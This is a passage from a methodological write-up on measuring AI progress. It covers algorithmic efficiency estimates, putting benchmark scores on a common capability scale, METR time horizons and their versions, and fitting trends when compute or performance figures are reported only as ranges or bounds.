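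Two other figures from 2026 are easy to misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, but that range comes from a 2024 study, so it shouldn't count as new evidence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 10 times a year for effective compute, which looks like Ho's best guess. The 10 times figure already includes better hardware and higher spending, so multiplying a run's FLOP by it would count the growth in compute twice.

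### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. The contest in Gundlach's analysis leaves out better data and post-training, while estimates based on released models include both, along with anything else that lowers the reported compute.

Distillation is the most awkward case because the developer usually reports only the small model's compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Estimates that track the model reaching each capability level with the least compute are likely to include many distilled models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses this method. Such estimates describe how fast others can catch up to a given level of performance, so they are a poor guide to how much more the leading developers can now achieve with the same compute.

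Mertens and colleagues show how much the definition of training efficiency matters within a single dataset. They find a 7.5-fold gain from shared progress, or about 2-fold a year. The compute needed to reach modest scores fell by much more, up to 8,000-fold, because that figure also includes differences between developers and between individual models.

A second source of disagreement is developers' choice of compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that developers with better methods may systematically choose larger or smaller runs. The usual method underestimates the rate of progress if they choose larger runs, because it credits some of their skill to compute, and overestimates it if they choose smaller ones. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* describes a simulation in which the error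 reached a factor of four. It also includes a more speculative calculation, which suggests that the 2024 estimate could be nine times too high.

A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to adjust. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that replacing an older type of network with a transformer gave a 6.3-fold gain at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10^16. If progress makes the curve steeper, a small run should get a smaller multiplier than a large run from the same year. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the multiplier for a commercial model has to be extrapolated over at least five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists efficiency estimates at several scales among the data that researchers still need.

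The two adjustments can also overlap, because historical estimates of algorithmic progress include the gain from switching to Chinchilla's ratio of parameters to tokens. An analyst who converts an old run to its compute-optimal equivalent and then applies a historical rate corrects for that switch twice. The simplest remedy is to estimate the rate from data that already include the compute-optimal correction.

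### GPT-5 and Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4 in 2025. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 used about a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, yet its capability score was slightly higher, at 2.65 against 2.51. With their average k, the difference in scores is equivalent to another factor of 2.3 in compute, so GPT-5's training was roughly 11 times as efficient per FLOP.

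Adjusting for date barely narrows this fivefold gap. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, one month of progress accounts for a factor of only 1.16. Attributing the whole gap to one month of progress would imply a rate of 5^12, or more than 200 million times a year. Ho and colleagues use this example to warn against inferring rates of progress from pairs of models.

The more likely explanation is a difference in training method. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Most developers had been using about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, but new techniques for training reasoning models let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match the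 performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million.

Some of the apparent efficiency may come from how analysts count compute. If a larger model generated training data for GPT-5, the compute used by that model may be missing from GPT-5's total. Analysts who record pre-training and post-training compute in separate columns can let the two have different returns. They should also allow for differences between developers. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for the same capability differs between developers by up to a factor of 61.

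### Adjusting first or inside the fit

An analyst can multiply each run's compute by an efficiency factor before fitting, or fit the efficiency gain together with the return to compute. Adjusting first suits a small pool. The compute of leading models rises almost in step with their release date, so a fit to a few dozen models can hardly separate the two effects. When Ho and colleagues put the release date directly into a regression, the estimated efficiency gain jumped from 6 to 20 times a year. An outside estimate of the gain avoids this problem, especially if it comes from controlled experiments.

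The main risk of adjusting first is that the outcome ends up defining the input. Suppose an analyst works out each model's recipe quality, b, from its own score and then uses it to adjust that model's compute. With b₀ as the quality of the reference recipe, the formula for S gives

ln(adjusted compute) = ln C + (b − b₀)/k = (S − b₀)/k

The developer's actual compute has cancelled out. A plot of scores against adjusted compute would be a perfect straight line with slope k, even if the original compute figures were random numbers. Using one yearly rate for all models is a milder version of the same mistake if the rate was estimated from the models in the pool, because the fit will tend to return the slope assumed in that estimate.

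The compute-optimal correction avoids this problem when the outcome is an exam score or a time horizon, because it uses only N and D. It fails when the outcome is loss, because the compute-optimal equivalent then restates the loss that the formula predicts, and a good fit would show only that the formula works. For loss, the analyst should fit N and D directly.

Estimating efficiency as part of the fit carries its uncertainty into the other results and can show when an adjustment is unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues fitted their curve of attainable scores to earlier models and tested it on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of the expected share. On the mathematics benchmarks, the attainable score kept rising. Applying a standard efficiency multiplier to every benchmark would have added progress that the four stable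 ones don't show.

The best approach for most pools is to combine ladders and released models. Ladders, each with its own intercept, show the return to compute, and released models show the total gain over time. Outside estimates of g can serve as a prior, a starting range that the data then narrow, if the estimates don't come from the same models.

An invented example shows why an estimate of efficiency growth should stay with the compute slope used to calculate it. Over two years, the best models' compute grows 25-fold, or 1.4 orders of magnitude, and their log-odds on an exam rise by 1.7. If ladders show a slope of 0.5 log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute, compute explains 0.7 of the rise. The other 1.0 is equivalent to two more orders of magnitude of compute, so efficiency improved 10-fold a year. If the slope is 0.7 instead, compute explains 0.98 and efficiency improved only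 3.3-fold a year.

Both versions predict a rise of 0.85 a year as long as compute keeps growing at the same rate. If compute stops growing, the first predicts 0.50 a year and the second 0.36. An analyst who fixes g at 10 before fitting would see only the first version.

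## Putting capability scores on one scale

GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Grok 4 scores 2.51 on a capability scale that combines dozens of benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). There is no fixed formula for converting a score on one benchmark into a score on another, so researchers have to estimate the relationship from models tested on both.

### Percentages and the logit scale

Evaluators usually report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. This percentage has a floor on multiple-choice exams, because guessing among four options scores about 25%. It also has a ceiling below 100% if the answer key contains mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers of the original FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had errors, so even a perfect model could have scored only about 57% on those tiers.

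Epoch AI corrects for both limits by rescaling:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Report B in the earlier table of invented reports gave 61% on a multiple-choice exam. That rescales to 48% if each question has four options and 57% if it has ten, so the analyst needs to know the number of options. The formula also assumes that a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. Epoch AI has found models that score below the guessing floor because they put their answers in the wrong format, and rescaling would give them a negative score.

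Even after rescaling, percentage points do not have a constant value. Going from 90% to 95% halves the number of mistakes, while going from 50% to 55% removes only a tenth of them. The logit, or log-odds, accounts for this:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the logit scale, going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, and going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so a straight line fitted to them never predicts a score above 100%.

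The logit transformation magnifies noise near 0% and 100%. On a 100-question exam, one more wrong answer lowers the logit by 0.04 at a score of 50% and by 0.70 at 99%. At exactly 0% or 100% the logit is infinite, and no transformation can recover how far the model's ability was beyond the exam's range.

### Linking benchmarks through shared models

A logit of zero on an easy exam still means less than a logit of zero on a hard one. Ho and colleagues dealt with this in their 2025 paper by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark together with the capability of each model:

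score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the reverse of the logit and turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
- C_m is the capability of model m. It is not training compute, which also goes by the letter C.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, which is the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- α_b is the slope of benchmark b. Scores rise quickly with capability on a benchmark with a large α_b.

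In an invented example of linking, models P and Q score 50% and 73% on a reference benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so their capabilities are 0 and 1. They score 12% and 50% on a harder benchmark, so its difficulty is 1 and its slope is 2. Model R was tested only on the harder benchmark, where its score of 73% implies a capability of 1.5. The equation predicts that R would score 82% on the reference benchmark.

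The real data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with three or fewer scores, because such models do little to link benchmarks. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimising the squared error of the predicted scores.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine this scale's zero point or units. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does adding 5 to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A model's capability score is then the logit of its predicted WinoGrande score. GPT-5's 2.65 corresponds to 93%, and the original GPT-4's 1.60 to 83%. Using a different reference benchmark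 barely changed the results.

The equation explained 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. It fitted better on benchmarks with more data, with an average R² of 0.71 for those with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted equally well, so the fit gives no reason to prefer the logistic curve. Estimates for the newest benchmarks are the least reliable because nearly every model scores close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks as a result.

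Epoch AI now publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the same equation with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

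Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a model's index value can change when results for other models are added, because a single fit uses all the data. An analyst should take every value from the index as it stood on one day and record the date.

### One number for many abilities

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. In their data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell short. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Another analysis of much the same data found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first corresponds roughly to the capability score. The second is high for models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as is common among Claude models.

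Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These are useful for comparing models at a given time, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* cautions against using them to compare long-term progress between fields, because the method scales every field to rise at the same overall pace. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a version of the index with four abilities per model.

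The single score also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves, for example, would double its weight without adding any data. The overall trend is still fairly stable: leading models gained 0.55 units a year, and when Ho and colleagues left out random subsets of the benchmarks 100 times, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. A single capability score is therefore reasonable for tracking the frontier over time, but much weaker for comparing two developers or predicting performance in one field.

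### METR's time horizon and its versions

METR's time horizon uses the same curve with task length in place of difficulty. For each model, METR fits

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human expert, and h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In Epoch AI's equation the slope belongs to the benchmark, and in METR's it belongs to the model. METR usually quotes the horizon at a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. A table that omits the success rate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

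METR has also changed the set of tasks. Version 1.0 (March 2025) had 170 tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced a set of 228, after METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Between the two versions, GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%.

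In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made the fitted curves too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts the effect on recent models at up to 20%, so two version 1.1 figures for the same model can differ if one predates the correction. The FAQ on METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, still gives the version 1.0 value for GPT-5's horizon, about 2 hours 17 minutes.

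The choice of tasks and curve matters most for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to test them. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. Reasonable alternative curves changed the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks.

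### From capability to time horizon

Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability scores and the logarithm of METR's horizons:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

For GPT-5, the exponent is 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 = 5.20, and e^5.20 is 181. The formula is given without a unit, but METR measured a horizon of about two hours, so the unit must be minutes. The prediction is 31% above METR's version 1.0 estimate of 138 minutes, which Ho and colleagues used, and well inside METR's interval of 68 to 281 minutes. It is 15% below the version 1.1 estimate of 214 minutes.

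The table compares predictions for six models with METR's measurements, all in minutes.

| Model | C_m | Predicted | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 | 109 | Not measured |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 | 86 | 101 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |

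The predictions for the two Claude models are too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2 even on version 1.0. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the gap probably comes from the models' coding strength, which a single capability score doesn't capture. The predicted horizon also grows exponentially with the capability score, so a score that is 0.1 too high raises the prediction by 45%.

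Capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Analysts can't repeat this test with the current Epoch Capabilities Index because it now includes those time horizons among its 59 benchmarks, which would account for some of any agreement.

### How well the links hold

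Joining results from an old and a new version of a test requires knowing whether both use the same scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested this by fitting a line to new scores plotted against old ones for systems that had taken both versions. A slope of 1 means the new version only shifts the scores, so subtracting a constant corrects them. Any other slope means progress looks faster or slower on the new version.

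For seven systems with time horizons on both METR versions, Costa found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling on version 1.0 corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on version 1.1. The seven models with both values in METR's January table give a slope of 1.26. Costa's lower figure probably reflects METR's March correction.

That slope depends heavily on the two GPT-4 models, which are far weaker than the other five. Without them, the January figures give a slope of 1.03, and version 1.1 horizons are about 1.2 times as long. Costa checked the result by leaving out one system at a time, so at least one GPT-4 model always stayed in the fit. The evidence for a change of scale therefore mostly shows that the new tasks were harder for GPT-4.

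If report D's invented horizon of 50 minutes came from version 1.0, it would convert to 48 minutes on version 1.1 using a conversion based on all seven models, or 60 minutes using one based on the five newer models. Older models are a bigger problem because METR's 196-day doubling time for the whole period since 2019 uses version 1.0 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, even when the later values come from version 1.1. If the new tasks would have lowered those three models' horizons as they lowered GPT-4's, a doubling time measured entirely on version 1.1 would be shorter than 196 days.

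Costa's other test linked MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, to its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Six systems had scores on both, and the slope of the link depended on the scale used for the scores. The last column of the table shows why, using two invented models that score 80% and 90% on MMLU and 50% and 69% on MMLU-Pro.

| Scale | Costa's slope | Slope for the invented pair |
|---|---|---|
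| Logit | 0.976 | 1.00 |
| Probit (like the logit, but based on the normal curve) | 1.043 | 1.14 |
| Percentage points | 1.312 | 1.92 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.984 | 2.76 |

The invented models are 10 points apart on the old exam and 19 on the new one, so the slope in percentage points is 1.92. In logits the gap is 0.81 on both exams, so the slope is about 1. Taking the logarithm of the score exaggerates the difference between the two gaps most, because it measures proportional change, and the step from 80% to 90% is a rise of only an eighth. Logits and probits suit scores that have limits at both ends, but Costa points out that this does not make either one correct. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning, so a slope near 1 would not show that the two exams measure the same ability.

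Six or seven systems are also too few to measure a slope precisely. The standard error of a fitted slope, its typical error from noise, is roughly the scatter around the line divided by both the spread of the old scores and the square root of the number of systems. Costa's interval for the METR link implies a standard error of about 0.072. With seven systems, the true slope would have to differ from 1 by about 3.5 standard errors, or 0.25, to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

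Detecting a departure of 0.10 would take a standard error of about 0.034, less than half the current one. Halving a standard error takes about four times as many systems, and Costa calculates that the METR link needs 31. The MMLU link needs 23, because its points lie closer to the line relative to their spread. A 10% error in the slope is worth detecting because it would turn a 1,000-fold rise in time horizon into a 2,000-fold one.

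These numbers assume that any added systems would have the same scatter and spread as the existing ones. Choosing systems with a wider range of ability would help more than adding similar ones. If the spread of old scores doubled, about ten systems would be enough for the METR link. That would mean including models as weak as GPT-2 or GPT-3. METR did not remeasure these, partly because they would have needed major changes to the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work.

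### Tools, attempts and token budgets

The same model can get very different scores on the same version of a test. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, cite Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which scored 63.7% on MMLU with one evaluation program and 48.8% with another, a gap of 0.61 logits. Mertens and colleagues found that ten times the training compute adds 0.79 logits on MMLU-Pro. If the gain is the same on MMLU, changing the program had about the same effect on the score as using six times the training compute.

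For models that work through a task in many steps, the token budget can matter as much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
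| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam varied between models by almost as much as the average gains themselves, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore hide part of the progress between generations. This changes the slope of a trend, as does a parameter-counting error that grows with model size, so a separate intercept for each source would not correct it.

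Allowing multiple submissions also raises scores. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt at a task and gave credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 25.2 points with feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points without it. These scores do not belong in the same column as scores from a single submission.

Evaluators also change their methods. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes about eight runs per task, while METR's current page describes six. When METR moved its original tasks to a different evaluation platform, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Of five models, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference in task scores, so some of these changes are noise.

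Batzner and colleagues designed a standard record for evaluation results that covers who ran the test, how they accessed the model, the settings and how they calculated the score. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default. When two sources disagree, as with LLaMA, the database keeps both scores. The same approach works for a pooled table. With invented details, report D's entry could look like this:

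| Column | Entry for report D |
|---|---|
| Benchmark and version | METR time horizon, version 1.0 |
| Value as reported | 50 minutes at a 50% success rate |
| Date of the value | October 2025 |
| Evaluator | Independent of the developer |
| Scaffold and tools | Evaluator's standard scaffold, with a command line |
| Attempts per task | 8 separate runs, all counted |
| Feedback on answers | None |
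| Token budget per run | Not stated |
| Converted value | 48 to 60 minutes on version 1.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of token budgets, which would let analysts compare models at the same budget. Few reports do. When they don't, analysts can fit a trend to results from similar conditions, then check whether it changes when they add results from other conditions. Epoch AI instead takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. This works for measuring what models can do at their best, but it favours models that evaluators have tested in more ways.

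## Using reports that give only a range or a bound

Entries that give only a limit, such as report D's "more than 10^25 FLOP", are too common to discard. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models confirmed to have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might qualify but lacked confirmed training details. Including the 86 moved Anthropic and Alibaba up the ranking of developers, so a table of only confirmed figures underrepresents some developers.

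When a report gives only a range or a bound, an analyst can record those limits and fit a model that uses them directly, without inventing an exact value. Figures that are missing altogether have no limits to record, so they need other methods.

### Kinds of partial report

| Kind of report | Example | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded figure | Report A's 2,000 petaFLOP/s-days, if rounded to the nearest thousand | 1,500 | 2,500 |
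| Range | Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| One-sided statement | Report D's "more than 10^25 FLOP" | 10^25 FLOP | None |
| Graded estimate | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, good to within 31 times | 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Result beyond the test | A time horizon too long for the tasks | The longest reliable value | None |

Rounding rarely matters. If every value between report A's limits is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is the range's width divided by √12, or 0.06 orders of magnitude.

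An analyst using a range has to decide whether its limits are firm. Epoch AI derived the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic's comment that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, and gives no probability that the true figure lies inside it. The range has a standard deviation of 0.28 orders of magnitude if the limits are firm and every value is equally likely, and 0.29 if it is a 90% interval. The choice matters only for the tails, since a 90% interval allows for 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which firm limits rule out.

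Reports that give only a bound on compute tend to use the same few numbers because those numbers are legal thresholds. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes a US rule, issued near the end of the Biden administration, that used 10^26. A developer who says that a model is above a legal threshold is probably counting compute by the legal rules. The European Commission counts more than pre-training, so a model reported as "above 10^25" may have used less than that in pre-training alone. The lower bound recorded for its pre-training compute should therefore be below 10^25.

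Some bounds come from outside the company that trained the model. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, eight without a figure. For GPT-4.1, Epoch AI inferred the bound from the model's performance and the hardware OpenAI had at the time. It lists another 22 models that it believes are below 10^25 FLOP but cannot confidently rule out. These are judgements, so an analyst should enter them as estimates with wide error bars, not as firm limits.

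A database entry that looks like an exact value may also be a bound. Inflection, a US developer, reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, which used 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least as much and entered 1.0 × 10^25. In a pooled fit, that entry should be treated as a lower bound, with the reason noted.

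### Confidence grades as standard deviations

Epoch AI grades the figures in its database of AI models, and each grade corresponds to a 90% interval around the recorded value. In a normal distribution, 90% of values lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so dividing the half-width of the interval, in orders of magnitude, by 1.645 gives the standard deviation for that figure.

| Grade | 90% interval | Half-width (orders of magnitude) | Standard deviation |
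|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within 3 times | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Likely | Within 10 times | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Speculative | Within 31 times | 1.49 | 0.91 |

The conversion assumes that errors in log10 C follow a normal distribution centred on the recorded value. Epoch AI specifies only the interval, which other distributions could also fit. With a normal distribution, about 3% of speculative figures would be off by more than a factor of 100, compared with about 5% with a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails.

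The grade covers compute, parameters and dataset size together and describes the least certain of them, so a model with a well-documented training run but a guessed dataset size could have a poor grade and a good compute figure. "Confident" is also a broad category that includes both figures developers reported directly, which leave little room for error, and estimates that rely on a guess about utilisation. If a guess of 30–50% is a 90% interval, its uncertainty is only about 0.07 orders of magnitude, a quarter of what the grade implies. An analyst who knows which input is uncertain should calculate the error from that input and use the grade only as a fallback.

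Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels estimates as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. These labels are not interchangeable with those in Epoch AI's documentation, because the list labels GPT-4 "low-precision" while the documentation uses it as an example of a speculative estimate.

Epoch AI estimated compute from benchmark scores for some models on the list. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.43, between the values for "confident" and "likely". Five of the seven test estimates that Epoch AI shows were too high, so the errors may not be centred on zero. The compute estimates also shouldn't be used in a fit of scores against compute, because they were derived from scores.

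### What midpoints and bounds do to a slope

Replacing a partial report with a single number, usually the limit or the middle of the range, is quick but can distort the fitted trend, as an invented example shows. Four models took 10^24, 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP to train and have time horizons of 1, 3.2, 10 and 32 hours. On logarithmic axes they lie on a line with a slope of 0.5. Suppose the developers of the two largest models publish only a range or a bound for compute, or the evaluator cannot measure horizons above 16 hours.

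| What the analyst enters | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| The true values | 0.50 |
| 10^25 FLOP for both large models, reported as "above 10^25" | 1.00 |
| The logarithmic midpoint for both, reported as "10^25 to 10^27" | 0.64 |
| The ordinary midpoint for both, reported as "10^25 to 10^27" | 0.46 |
| 16 hours for the largest model's time horizon | 0.41 |

Using the bound as the compute value moves the large models left on the graph and doubles the slope. Using the bound as the performance value moves the best model down and makes the slope too shallow. An analyst who does both makes errors in opposite directions and has no reason to expect them to cancel.

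The range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an ordinary midpoint of 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP and a logarithmic midpoint of 3.3 × 10^25, which is close to the 3.4 × 10^25 that Epoch AI entered. The logarithmic midpoint is the better choice because the fit uses logarithms, but the fitting program will still treat it as an exact measurement and report too small an error for the slope.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they pool studies that report exposure, such as daily alcohol intake, in categories with an open-ended top one. They commonly assign each category its midpoint and assume that the top one is as wide as the one below it. For compute, if the category below ran from 10^24 to 10^25, this would place "above 10^25" at 10^25.5, the midpoint on a log scale. This is better than using the bound, but the result still depends on an assumed width.

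### When the outcome is a range

Most fitting programs look for the line that makes the observed data most probable. For each model, the line predicts an outcome μ, and real outcomes scatter around it with standard deviation s. If the evaluator gives an exact outcome, its contribution to the likelihood is the height of the normal curve at that point. If the evaluator says only that the outcome lies between l and u, its contribution is the probability of that whole interval:

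Φ((u − μ)/s) − Φ((l − μ)/s)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. All the quantities are on the scale of the fit, so time horizons are entered as logarithms. If there is no upper limit, the first term is 1, and if there is no lower limit, the second is 0. The line and its scatter supply a distribution for the outcome, so there is no need to guess where in the interval it lies.

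The next table applies the formula to a horizon reported as "above 16 hours", with an invented scatter of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The last column shows the height of the normal curve, as a share of its peak, if the analyst enters 16 hours as an exact value.

| Horizon predicted by the line | Entered as "above 16 hours" | Entered as exactly 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 16 hours | 0.50 | 1.00 |
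| 30 hours | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 100 hours | 1.00 | 0.03 |

A line that predicts 100 hours is consistent with a report of "above 16 hours", but it looks almost impossible if the report is entered as exactly 16. Entered as a bound, the report counts against lines that predict too low a value and has almost no effect on lines that predict well above 16 hours.

For narrow ranges, the formula gives nearly the same fit as the midpoint would. Report D's horizon, for example, converts to between 48 and 60 minutes, a width of 0.1 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the scatter of 0.3.

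### Time horizons above the measurable range

METR's time horizons are now the most important case of performance beyond what a test can measure. If a model solves more than half of the longest tasks, its fitted success curve crosses 50% at some longer task length, and where it crosses depends on the assumed shape of the curve. No task in METR's suite is longer than 30 hours, and by early 2026 the suite was "nearly saturated", according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

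Estimates become uncertain when a model nears the limit of what a task suite can measure, as Claude Opus 4.6 did. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* counts 19 tasks in the suite that should take people more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR's estimate for the model was 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that nobody could tell from so wide an interval whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact.

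METR introduced its 16-hour limit on reliable measurements in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

METR's highest horizon estimates can fall when a model's results improve. In one check, METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with perfect scores. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The original failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

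One remedy is to fit all models with the same slope, so that weaker models' results help determine the shape of the strongest models' curves. METR found that a shared slope predicted held-out results better than any alternative it tried. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, confirmed this on 26 AI systems, with the shared slope beating METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. METR publishes its raw data, so an analyst can refit the horizons this way before pooling them.

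If the analyst has only the published horizons, two rules cover most cases.

- Below 16 hours, use the estimate with an error that can differ on each side. For Opus 4.6, METR's interval corresponds to standard deviations of about 0.18 orders of magnitude below the estimate and 0.38 above it. A single symmetric error would either overstate the chance of a short horizon or understate the chance of a long one.
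- Above 16 hours, enter "above 16 hours" and use the interval formula. The scatter s must include METR's measurement error as well as the scatter of models around the line, because a model with a true horizon of 12 hours could by chance have an estimate of 20. With an invented 0.20 for the scatter and 0.25 for the measurement error, s is √(0.20² + 0.25²), or 0.32.

The rule for long horizons has to apply to every model with an estimate above 16 hours. If the analyst drops only the estimates that look implausibly high, the trend will be too flat.

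Neither rule corrects errors in the task lengths. METR averages the times of people who completed a task, but for 29% of the tasks it had too few usable times and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR estimates that 80% of individual completion times are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high. METR's rough correction for this lowers the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

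Accounting for failed human attempts changes the estimate in the opposite direction. If a person gives up after five hours, the task would have taken that person more than five hours, so a failed attempt gives a lower bound on completion time. METR's average leaves these attempts out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for them raises horizons by 28–47%. It is unclear which of the two corrections is larger. The doubling time changed by less than 10% across ErnestScribbler's variations, so a pooled fit can rely more on the growth rate than on the level. He could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

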